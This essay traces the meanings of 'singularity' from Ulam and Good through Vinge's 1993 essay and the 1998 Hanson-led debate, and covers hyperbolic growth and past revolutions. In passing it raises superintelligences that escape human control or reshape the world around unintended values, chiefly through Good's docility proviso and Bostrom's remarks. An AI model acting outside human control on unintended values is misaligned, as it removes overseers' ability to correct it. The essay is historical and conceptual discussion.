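# What the word "singularity" covers: Vinge's superhuman intelligence, earlier technological revolutions and later redefinitions

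## What is the dispute about the word "singularity"?

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of minds more intelligent than any human's. He called this superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson concluded that humanity's switches to farming and to industry "constituted singularities".

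In Vinge's sense of the word, no singularity had happened when he wrote, and neither the plough nor the steam engine counts as one. Hanson applies the word to at least two past events, so a future singularity would be at least the third. Much of the dispute is over the label, since the two men could agree on every date, population figure and growth rate of the last ten thousand years and still disagree about which events to call singularities.

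The choice of label also affects what counts as evidence. Hanson groups the arrival of machine intelligence with the arrival of farming and industry, which makes growth records from those periods "some of the few concrete guides available" to what would follow. Vinge compared it instead to the rise of human beings among the animals. If his comparison is right, the history of farming and industry is a much poorer guide to the event, and using the same name for all three would be misleading.

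### The two borrowed images

Mathematicians call a point a singularity when a function has no value there or stops being well behaved in some other way. The usual example is 1/x, which is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero has no answer. A function can also have a singularity without growing toward infinity. The absolute value of x is 0 at x = 0, but its graph turns a sharp corner there, so it has no slope at that point.

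Brad Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, thought that the curve of 1/x had inspired Vinge's metaphor because it climbs steeply and cannot be continued past its gap. He considered the comparison flawed because history has no such gap. Pre-verbal ancestors of humans could not have understood poetry, but nobody could identify the exact moment when language became fit for Shakespeare.

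The other source of the word is general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025) explains that physicists agree the theory allows for singularities but disagree about how to define them. Under the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that an observer could follow for only a finite time by her own clock, because there is no more spacetime for the path to continue through. The path does not count if it stops merely because someone drew the map of spacetime too small, and the technical versions add conditions to rule out some harmless cases. The geometry that would give the singularity a location fails where the path ends, so the singularity should not be pictured as an object sitting there.

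Some physicists accept singularities as a surprising feature of the universe. Many others think they mark the limit beyond which general relativity no longer describes anything, much as nobody believes in the infinities in older theories of point-like charges. The writer Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, traced the technological metaphor to this part of physics and quoted Stephen Hawking, for whom a singularity is where the laws of science and our power to predict break down. Hawking's description is closer to Vinge's meaning than the mathematical singularity of 1/x is, because Vinge described a point where "our old models must be discarded", and models can fail without anything becoming infinite.

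A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light, and the event horizon is its boundary. In the standard picture, the singularity lies at the black hole's centre. The distance from the singularity to the horizon is about three kilometres for a black hole with the mass of the Sun and a little less than a centimetre for one with the mass of the Earth.

An event horizon limits what outsiders can learn, but nothing unusual need happen at the horizon itself. Suppose an astronaut falls in and flashes a lamp at every tick of her watch. Observers at a safe distance receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals and never receive the one she sends as she crosses. To them she seems to hang just above the horizon, growing too faint to detect. She notices nothing as she crosses, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no set of local measurements could tell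 her where the horizon is.

Writers on technology have borrowed both the singularity and the event horizon as images, and have sometimes confused them. Brand explained the difference correctly, then spoke of an "imagined event horizon" a few decades off, past which people treat the future as unknowable. *The event horizon is near*, a short undated note, proposes renaming the singularity of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil an event horizon, because a singularity requires something actually infinite, while a horizon always seems further off to whoever is falling towards it. The distinction matters for the argument over past revolutions because a horizon can be crossed, so a change that was opaque to the people before it may look ordinary to the people after it.

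### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Infinity does come up in the mathematics of growth, but exponential growth has no singularity because the quantity remains finite at every date. For example, a quantity that doubles every 100 years will have doubled ten times after 1,000 years, reaching 1,024 times its original size. After 10,000 years it will have doubled a hundred times, and the multiple will be a 31-digit number, which is still finite.

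If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings end in years 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. The time left until year 200 halves with each doubling, so any number of doublings fits inside 200 years. This is hyperbolic growth. After t years, the quantity is 200/(200 − t) times its starting size, which is the function 1/x again, with the time remaining in place of x.

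| Years elapsed | Every doubling takes 100 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 187.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 199.8 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 4 | no value |

The two columns are equal at the start and end of the first century, so no one could tell from those two readings alone which process was at work.

*Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) compares exponential growth to a savings account with a fixed interest rate, where the amount added each year is proportional to the balance. In hyperbolic growth, the interest rate also rises in proportion to the balance, so twice the balance earns four times as much per year. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) writes the two rules for a population N as dN/dt = N/T and dN/dt =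 N²/C, where T and C are constants. The solution of the second is N = C/(t_s − t), which reaches infinity at the date t_s, the finite-time singularity.

No real population or economy can become infinite. Yakovenko says this about the human population, and Sornette and Cauwels expect faster-than-exponential growth in asset prices to end in a change of regime, which may be a crash. The formula must therefore stop being true by the date of its finite-time singularity, but that date alone does not show what happens instead.

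People on both sides of the debate constantly confuse exponential and hyperbolic growth. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a critic of the singularity idea, summarised it in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) as exponential technological growth worked through to its logical conclusion. But exponential growth produces ever larger numbers without singling out any date. Templeton wrote that 1/x climbs "exponentially" near zero, when it climbs hyperbolically. Vinge also spoke of an "exponential runaway", but the mistake matters little in his case because his definition depends on the kind of mind that technology creates, not on a particular curve.

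A post from the Foresight Institute, *singularity part 2*, makes the opposite mistake. It grants that a smarter-than-human machine could build a better version of itself, which could do the same, but objects that positive feedback loops produce exponentials and never singularities. That is true under the first of Yakovenko's rules but not the second. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) reproduces an example of the stronger feedback by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence. In his example, computers as able as humans take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computing power becomes infinite after four years. The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky said in the same exchange that he meant it as an illustration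 of feedback and did not think it a plausible course of events. Calling the process "feedback" does not establish whether machines that improve machines would follow either rule.

### The two revolutions

The agricultural revolution began roughly 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, when some groups of hunter-gatherers started to settle and raise crops and animals. Hanson puts the world's population at that time at only about four million, and Yakovenko's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4.5 million. Land feeds many more people when it is farmed than when it is hunted, and farming communities grew until they made up most of the world's population. The switch took a few thousand years and brought permanent villages, stored food and, in time, cities and states.

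Growth after that was faster than before but still slow. According to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), world population was about 300 million two thousand years ago and took more than sixteen centuries to double.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the eighteenth century and spread. Machines took over work that muscle, wind and water had done, factories replaced workshops, and coal, later joined by oil and gas, supplied the power. According to the estimates used in Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, world output had been doubling about every 900 years before then, and within a few centuries it was doubling about every 15 years.

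Population growth also sped up sharply. Yakovenko's curves bend in 1693, when the world had about 580 million people and growth became roughly four times as fast. By 2023 there were about eight billion people. He attributes the bend to the onset of industry and the massive use of fossil fuels, although historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution some decades later. All the figures for earlier centuries are reconstructions, and Hanson concedes that nobody knows precisely how or why industry took off.

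### Six senses of the word

Writers have since used "singularity" in at least six ways.

- Superhuman intelligence: technology creates a mind, of whatever make, that clearly surpasses the best human minds.
- Prediction horizon: the future reaches a point past which present observers cannot usefully foresee or understand events.
- Accelerating change: technology advances along smooth, steepening curves, a claim associated above all with Kurzweil.
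- Intelligence explosion: machines design better machines, which design better ones still, as the statistician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s.
- Jump in growth: the economy switches, within a short time, to doubling many times faster than before.
- Finite-time singularity: a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity at a definite date, which Johansen and Sornette put at 2052, give or take ten years.

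One future could satisfy several of these senses at once, and many people who use the word have such a future in mind. But one sense can also hold without another. Hanson's own scenario needs only machines that do most mental work about as well as people do and are cheap enough to copy in vast numbers. Growth would then jump even though no single mind surpassed the best human ones. Conversely, if the makers of a superhuman mind kept it away from the economy, Vinge's condition would hold, but the mind would not affect growth statistics while it remained isolated.

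## How did the word come to be applied to technology?

### A conversation reported in 1958

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in a long obituary of John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Stanislaw Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society, and the word appears in one sentence. Von Neumann had worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computers.

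In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

The sentence doesn't mention computers or any mind other than the human one. A few pages later, Ulam described von Neumann's work on computing, his unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but didn't connect any of this with the singularity. Just before mentioning the singularity, he described von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, since "the interests of humanity may change". In that context, the singularity sounds more like the end of a way of life than the arrival of an intelligent machine.

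It is also unclear whose word it was. Ulam put the remark about changing interests in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own. He used none for the next sentence, which contains "singularity", and he did not say who was speaking or when. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste". Vinge and many others have credited the word to von Neumann, which is plausible, but Ulam did not say so.

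Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term. Near an essential singularity, a function has no settled tendency, unlike 1/x, which grows in size without limit near zero. The standard example is e^(1/x), which is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1, and the values on the two sides move further apart as x approaches zero. If the phrase was meant technically, it suggests a breakdown of prediction more than growth to infinity.

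Another remark by Ulam supports that reading. He wrote that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, but it cannot supply a value at an essential singularity. Ulam did not link the two remarks, however, and he may have used "essential" only in its everyday sense.

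Ulam's sentence leaves open whether farming or industry would count as a singularity. Human affairs as hunter-gatherers knew them did not continue either. But he wrote only of a singularity that seemed to lie ahead.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In this history, machine minds first appear in I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to the footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Most sections of *Speculations* are about meaning, memory and assemblies of brain cells, because Good wanted to know how to design an ultraintelligent machine. He began by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

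The famous argument is only a few lines long, and Vinge (1993) quoted it almost in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The argument goes as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
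4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the twentieth century ended.

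The third step follows from the first two, since the definition already includes skill at design. The fourth needs a further premise. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and later generations add another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. The improvements would never end, but they would never add up to more than 20 per cent. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like this, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that. Later writers who took up Good's argument had to supply the missing premise or dispute it.

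Good called the process an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the concept "later known as" the technological singularity, and he did describe the mechanism before anyone attached the word to it. He also touched on the difficulty of prediction, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

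His argument doesn't support counting past technological revolutions as singularities. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, so the Industrial Revolution also involved feedback, but people designed all of the engines.

### From a conference panel to a magazine column

Vinge had been writing fiction about heightened intelligence since the 1960s. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to his own 2001 account, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. He recalled that it occurred to him there that a machine with human-equivalent intelligence would very soon make things very different. The creative drive would no longer come from people, so what followed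 would be "in some sense unknowable".

Vinge gave more detail in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said the panel took place at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where he also met the roboticist Hans Moravec for the first time. Moravec agreed with everything Vinge was saying but told him he would not use the word "singularity" for it. The conference was evidently AAAI-82, the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which Vinge mentioned by name in a 1998 email.

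These are all Vinge's own memories, written down sixteen to twenty-six years afterwards. They agree with one another, but the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no printed example from before January 1983 and still lists an earlier one as wanted. The 1983 example is a column of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine. Vinge calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

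In his *Omni* column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. The image comes from physics and does not involve a growth curve. In Ulam's report, technology in general brings familiar human affairs to an end, whereas in Vinge's column it first has to produce a greater mind.

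Vinge thought the singularity was already troubling science-fiction writers. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress, or its world would not remain intelligible. His own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem in a different way. Its characters skip long stretches of time inside fields that stop it, so they miss whatever happened and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. Some think there was a singularity, others suspect a catastrophe, and nobody in the book finds out for certain.

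A looser meaning appeared in print soon afterwards. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in the magazine *Analog* in April 1989, a character attributes the idea to Vinge and then explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The part of the explanation quoted in the dictionary doesn't mention a superhuman mind. The dictionary's own definition is just as broad. It starts with the point at which technological innovation "radically transforms society", a description that steam power would easily fit, and includes artificial intelligence only as the special case.

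### The essay for NASA

Vinge made his fullest statement in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In his abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after.

Vinge described the singularity in the essay without formally defining it. He first predicted that technology would create "entities with greater than human intelligence". He then described what would follow and proposed calling "this event" a singularity, a point at which existing models fail and "a new reality rules". He initially named superhumanity as the essence of the singularity, and later the "intellectual runaway" that he expected it to start. Superhumanity could occur without a runaway, since a superhuman mind might fail to produce a better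 one. Vinge saw no reason why it should fail, so he never had to choose between the two in the essay. In his 2001 account he chose superhumanity, writing that the "fundamental reason" for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human.

He listed four ways in which this might come about:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, perhaps together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
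- The links between computers and people become so close that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. In the last two, the superhuman minds would belong to altered or assisted people. Vinge called the use of computers to strengthen human thinking "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because people already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. He also thought the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

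Intelligence amplification makes the boundary of Vinge's definition harder to draw. He granted that every improvement in people's access to information is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence, and he thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. But writing and printing also improved access to information, and if every such gain counted, the singularity would have begun with the invention of writing. The definition avoids this by requiring superhuman intelligence, though the essay gives no test for when a person with tools has reached it.

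Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "in thirty years" for thirty years. He based the estimate mainly on steady improvement in computer hardware, but experts disagreed widely about how much more improvement was needed. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

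If computing power doubled every two years, a gap of a factor of 1,000 would close in about twenty years, while a gap of a factor of ten billion would take about sixty-six, until around 2058. Vinge accepted that a gap as large as the second might mean no singularity at all. In notes added in 2003, he still considered his dates reasonable but thought the 1993 text had missed the strongest objection, which was that people might get the hardware and never learn to organise it into anything superhuman because they couldn't manage large software projects. The window is a forecast and not part of the definition, so the word will keep Vinge's meaning even if 2030 passes without a superhuman mind.

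### Why he compared it to the rise of humankind

Vinge compared the coming change to "the rise of human life on Earth", rather than to the invention of farming or the steam engine, because he expected a similar jump in the speed of solving problems. Animals can adapt and even invent, he argued, but often no faster than natural selection, in which each variation is tried in the real world and the failures die. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would have the same kind of advantage over people.

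By this standard, the agricultural and industrial revolutions were changes within the human era. They transformed what people ate, made and burned, but human minds solved the problems before and after. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) compared the singularity first with the printing press, agriculture and fire, which he grouped together as inventions, and then with the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. Of the latter he wrote, "Perhaps this is the closest analogy". He had told *Wired* much the same in a 1995 interview, which Elon University excerpts. Vinge gives no separate argument in the slides for treating agriculture as a lesser event, so that case rests on what he wrote in 1993 about how minds solve problems.

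One weakness in that case is that the advantage he described is speed, and elsewhere in the essay he doubted that speed alone would matter so much. He called a human-level mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and one that is better in kind "strong superhumanity", and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it would not, faster simulation alone might produce something like a very large, very fast staff of human researchers, which an economist could reasonably compare to the Industrial Revolution. The comparison with the origin of humanity requires strong superhumanity. Vinge admitted it was hard to say anything precise about that kind, and he wrote of the months after the event, "I have only analogies to point to".

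### A glut of technical riches

In the 1993 essay, Vinge cited Ulam's sentence as an early appearance of the idea, but wrote that von Neumann, though he had used the word, seemed to be thinking of "normal progress" and not of superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhumanity essential, and wrote that without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He had already said in *Omni* what would cause a singularity. Here he also ruled out ordinary progress, however fast, and he seems to have been the first to do so explicitly.

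For the word "glut", Vinge cited Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969). Later in the essay he described a future of this type, in which engineers build very powerful hardware but nothing ever wakes up. Hardware performance levels off because they cannot automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge noted that Stent himself had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset Stent's forecast.

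Vinge's view also differed in substance from the one Ulam attributed to von Neumann. In Ulam's 1958 sentence, technology keeps accelerating until life as people know it cannot go on. In Vinge's account, technology that depends on unaided human minds eventually stalls at the limits of those minds, and only a greater intelligence can carry it further. One can accept his definition and reject this forecast. Someone might think, for instance, that human researchers could keep progress going for centuries, while still agreeing that no singularity in Vinge's sense had occurred.

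By 2001 he described the relationship more generously. He said the two ideas had the same result, because in both, technology leads to a situation that nobody can know in advance. They differed over the cause. If unknowability alone made a singularity, whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions counted would depend on whether people before them could have foreseen what came next. Vinge requires a superhuman mind, so under his definition those revolutions don't count, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

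### The listener at AAAI-82

Another piece of evidence from the 1982 conference points the other way. In the 1998 email, which Finney and colleagues reproduce, Vinge ranked several ways a singularity might happen. One was the "Metaman" scenario, named after a 1993 book by Gregory Stock about humans and machines merging into a single global organism. Vinge expected it to begin very gently, and added in brackets that someone in the audience at AAAI-82 had "figured this version had happened centuries ago".

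Stock's book came out eleven years after the conference, so the listener cannot have meant it, and Vinge must have been matching an old remark to the scenario it most resembled. He did not record the listener's name, any reasons for the remark, or which century the listener had in mind. But if his memory was right, someone at the conference where he recalled first using the term was already saying that the singularity had happened.

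The listener may have been stretching the word to cover any great social change, in which case Vinge's answer to von Neumann deals with the point. Or the listener may have accepted that a singularity requires a superhuman intelligence and believed that society already was one, since its members, books and machines together know far more than any individual. This is harder for Vinge to dismiss, because his second route allows a network and its users to count as one superhuman entity, and in his 2005 slides he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He also allowed there that the exact beginning and end of a slow transition might be "a matter of debate". His networks differ from a society with libraries and markets because they "wake up", but he did not explain how anyone would tell that this had happened.

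## What did Vinge mean by a horizon, and how much did he think lay beyond it?

In the 1993 essay, Vinge returned to science-fiction writers, saying that those who tried to work out future technology in detail increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to the unknowable much sooner.

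The term "prediction horizon" entered the discussion five years later, in 1998, when Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each in writing. A two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Hanson gathered the results in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

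One of the thirteen, the writer Damien Broderick, passed on a classification by Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators. Sandberg had found three different things that people called a singularity:

- The Transcension: people augment themselves or move their minds into computers, and so become something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point: the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and starts to level off.
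- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon: a date after which people today cannot predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too strange.

Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas. Discussions of it tended to end with someone saying that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end an inquiry by appealing to God's will.

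In his reply to Broderick, Vinge said the wall or prediction horizon was "part of what I wanted to convey". He traced the image to general relativity and explained it as a place "where a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". This is much milder than an opaque wall, because it allows what lies beyond to be described. Later in the debate he said he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", partly because "horizon" suggested earlier technological changes that human minds had managed to absorb.

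People also credit Vinge with the phrase "horizon of perception", but it has no known source in his writings and is best treated as a paraphrase. Others have used similar wording. In the emails that Finney and colleagues reproduce, Michael Lorrey called the singularity "the horizon of any man's vision of the future", and a later essay about Vinge is titled *The Limits of Perception*. The paraphrase is slightly inaccurate because Vinge's favourite example illustrates a limit on understanding rather than perception. A goldfish can see the room around it but has no idea what the people in it are doing.

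### Why a greater mind would block the view

A novelist can write about a tool that nobody has built, because the people using it would want things and make plans much as the novelist does. An author in 1900 could not have designed a moon rocket, but could have worked out a good deal about what people would do with one.

This method stops working when a character is more intelligent than the writer, because the writer has to supply the character's plans and can only think of plans that a human mind could think of. An author can imitate a faster mind by spending a month on a decision that the character makes in a second, or by choosing the solution first and then inventing a problem to fit it. But these tricks cannot produce an idea that no human being would have.

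Vinge met the problem early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with raised intelligence, and the natural sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. He later recalled that when he tried to write something like that, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it and told him that he couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else.

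Forecasters would face the same difficulty as the novelist if superhuman minds came to direct events, because the future would then depend on what those minds thought of. Someone who forecasts the effects of an ordinary invention may get nearly everything wrong, but at least knows what kind of mind will be using it.

This argument shows only that people could not reproduce a superhuman mind's thoughts in advance. To conclude that they could know nothing about the world such a mind would make, one must also assume that everything important about that world depends on those thoughts and that nobody could infer any of it another way. Most of Vinge's critics in 1998 accepted the first claim, at least in part, and disputed the second.

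### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge explained how this differed from ordinary surprise by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. If someone with a time machine brought Twain forward to 1997, Vinge thought, it would take a day or two to explain to him how the world worked, and Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen commentators, reproduced the comparison in a tribute after Vinge's death in 2024.

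Twain would lack only information, while the goldfish lacks a mind that could use it. Vinge believed past technical progress had left people in Twain's position, but that progress after the singularity would leave them in the goldfish's. He called the change "unknowable in a different way than technology change has been in the past".

The comparison is about whether someone could understand a changed world with the help of a guide, not whether anyone could have foreseen it. Nobody in Twain's lifetime predicted the world of 1997 in any detail, so Twain was behind a prediction horizon too, but Vinge thought he could have caught up. The same goes for people before the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A hunter-gatherer could not have foreseen cities, but had a human brain and could have learned to live in a city, even if it took much longer than Twain's day or two.

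Vinge kept using the goldfish comparison for the rest of his life. In 2008 he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand the interview they were having, and the comparison came up again in a 2019 interview with Pesce. It is vivid, but in using it Vinge assumed what critics wanted him to prove, that the gap between people and superhuman minds would be the same kind of gap as the one between goldfish and people.

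### Two strengths of the claim

Vinge's boldest wording comes from the 1995 interview for *Wired*, which Kelly (2010) republished as *Singular Visionary*. Kelly described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function becomes infinite, and asked what a cultural singularity would be. Vinge replied that his own idea was "very narrow". He said that if people made machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human would soon follow, and the human era would end. He called this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

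His later statements vary in strength.

| Year | What Vinge said of the world after the singularity | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | "an opaque wall across the future" | NASA essay |
| 1995 | "completely unknowable" | Kelly |
| 1997 | "essentially unknowable" | More |
| 1998 | progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past" | Vinge |
| 2005 | "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" | Vinge |
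| 2008 | he was "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people | Orban |

In his 1998 replies, Vinge held two positions at once, so the table's entries need not mean that he retreated that year and then partly changed his mind. The "mild form" was that progress in a superhuman world would differ in quality from past progress and be less knowable. He thought this was still very credible. His intuition also led him to support the "strong version", that superhumans would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it. He said a more level-headed view had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

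One reliable and important prediction about the world after the singularity would be enough to refute the strong claim. The mild claim could still be true even if people made many such predictions, because the claim is only that people would understand less than they did after earlier advances, and for a different reason.

Vinge's own practice also counts against the strong claim. He wrote that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". Hanson had asked him to rebuke admirers who treated the subject as off limits. Vinge did not do so, but he said that if the transition turned out to be gradual, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death. Hanson later wrote to the list that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge for some reason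 still liked to use the word.

### No infinity, and speed as a side effect

Infinity was not essential to Vinge's horizon, though people often take it to be part of the idea. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had objected that some resistance always brings runaway growth under control, and Vinge agreed that his version of the singularity did not require anything to become infinite. When Peter McCluskey complained about the word's mathematical associations, Vinge said that suggesting an infinity was probably its greatest weakness as a label.

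The other is speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three things:

- Verticality, in which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence, the creation of minds greater than human ones.
- Unpredictability, the claim that people do not know much about what comes afterwards and that such knowledge cannot be had.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, and Bostrom asked which belonged to the definition. If technology sped up and superintelligence arrived but people could still predict events, would there have been no singularity, or one that Vinge had misdescribed? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought leaving it open would make people talk past one another.

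Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". He based this on the comparison in the 1993 essay, that machines would outpace human thought much as human thought had outpaced natural selection. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when whatever does the thinking runs faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

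Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that many things influence progress, and that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a large difference. Such a threshold would explain the second observation, but the idea is hard to test before computers reach it. Hanson replied that Finney's argument still gave no reason to expect change as fast as Vinge expected.

Vinge's concept did not depend on either man being right. In the same debate, Vinge listed three broad possibilities: no recognisable singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A takeoff is the transition to a world with superhuman minds. By 2005 he described a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours and a soft one as taking years. Both would be singularities, so the word did not imply a particular speed.

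### What could people still know?

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He argued that if it were impossible to know anything about what lay beyond the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could anticipate the effects of present actions.

He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, forecasters could predict some of their behaviour using ordinary economic reasoning. Above all, people would create these minds and could therefore influence their values, and minds with advanced technology could reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and work out where each one led. Bostrom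 called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on a track they would keep moving towards its end.

It is reasonable to predict outcomes from a superintelligence's values, but the prediction depends on its creators giving it the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged this, and accepted that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with unintended values. He also conceded that people can know a goal without always knowing what achieving it would look like. If a superintelligence's goal were to create as much pleasure in the universe as possible, people might not be able to calculate how it would arrange matter, and they could not imagine how the resulting experiences would feel. He allowed that the experiences of posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as those of people are to goldfish.

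Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison for treating intelligence as a ladder on which a creature cannot understand anything far enough above it. He thought the important division was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that cannot. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express almost any claim, and far more restricted ones. People are on the general side of that line, and goldfish are on the restricted side. A superhuman mind might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but Hanson saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to people. He saw ahead a fog of possibilities that thickened with distance, as it always had, with no sharp edge.

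Damien Sullivan made a similar argument in more technical terms. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory, and he thought that many people could act as universal computers. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one as a large computer differs from a small one. He saw no evidence that anything differed from humans in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Vinge replied that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

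This argument depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time and memory." Suppose a mind thinks as humans do but a million times faster. To follow one day of its thinking step by step, a person would need a million days, or about 2,700 years. A human could understand all of it in principle, but no one would live long enough to finish. Summaries would help, but the reader would have to trust whoever wrote them. Sullivan himself allowed for what he called a practical singularity, in which much faster minds swamp everyone else.

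Vinge moved partway towards Hanson's position. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. The cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky had described the mind as a society of many simpler agents, and in those terms a superhuman would have a far more complicated society with a fairly ordinary decision-maker at the top. To others it might seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It is easy to imagine talking to such a creature, but its best decisions would come from processes that it might be unable to explain even to itself, so part of the horizon would remain.

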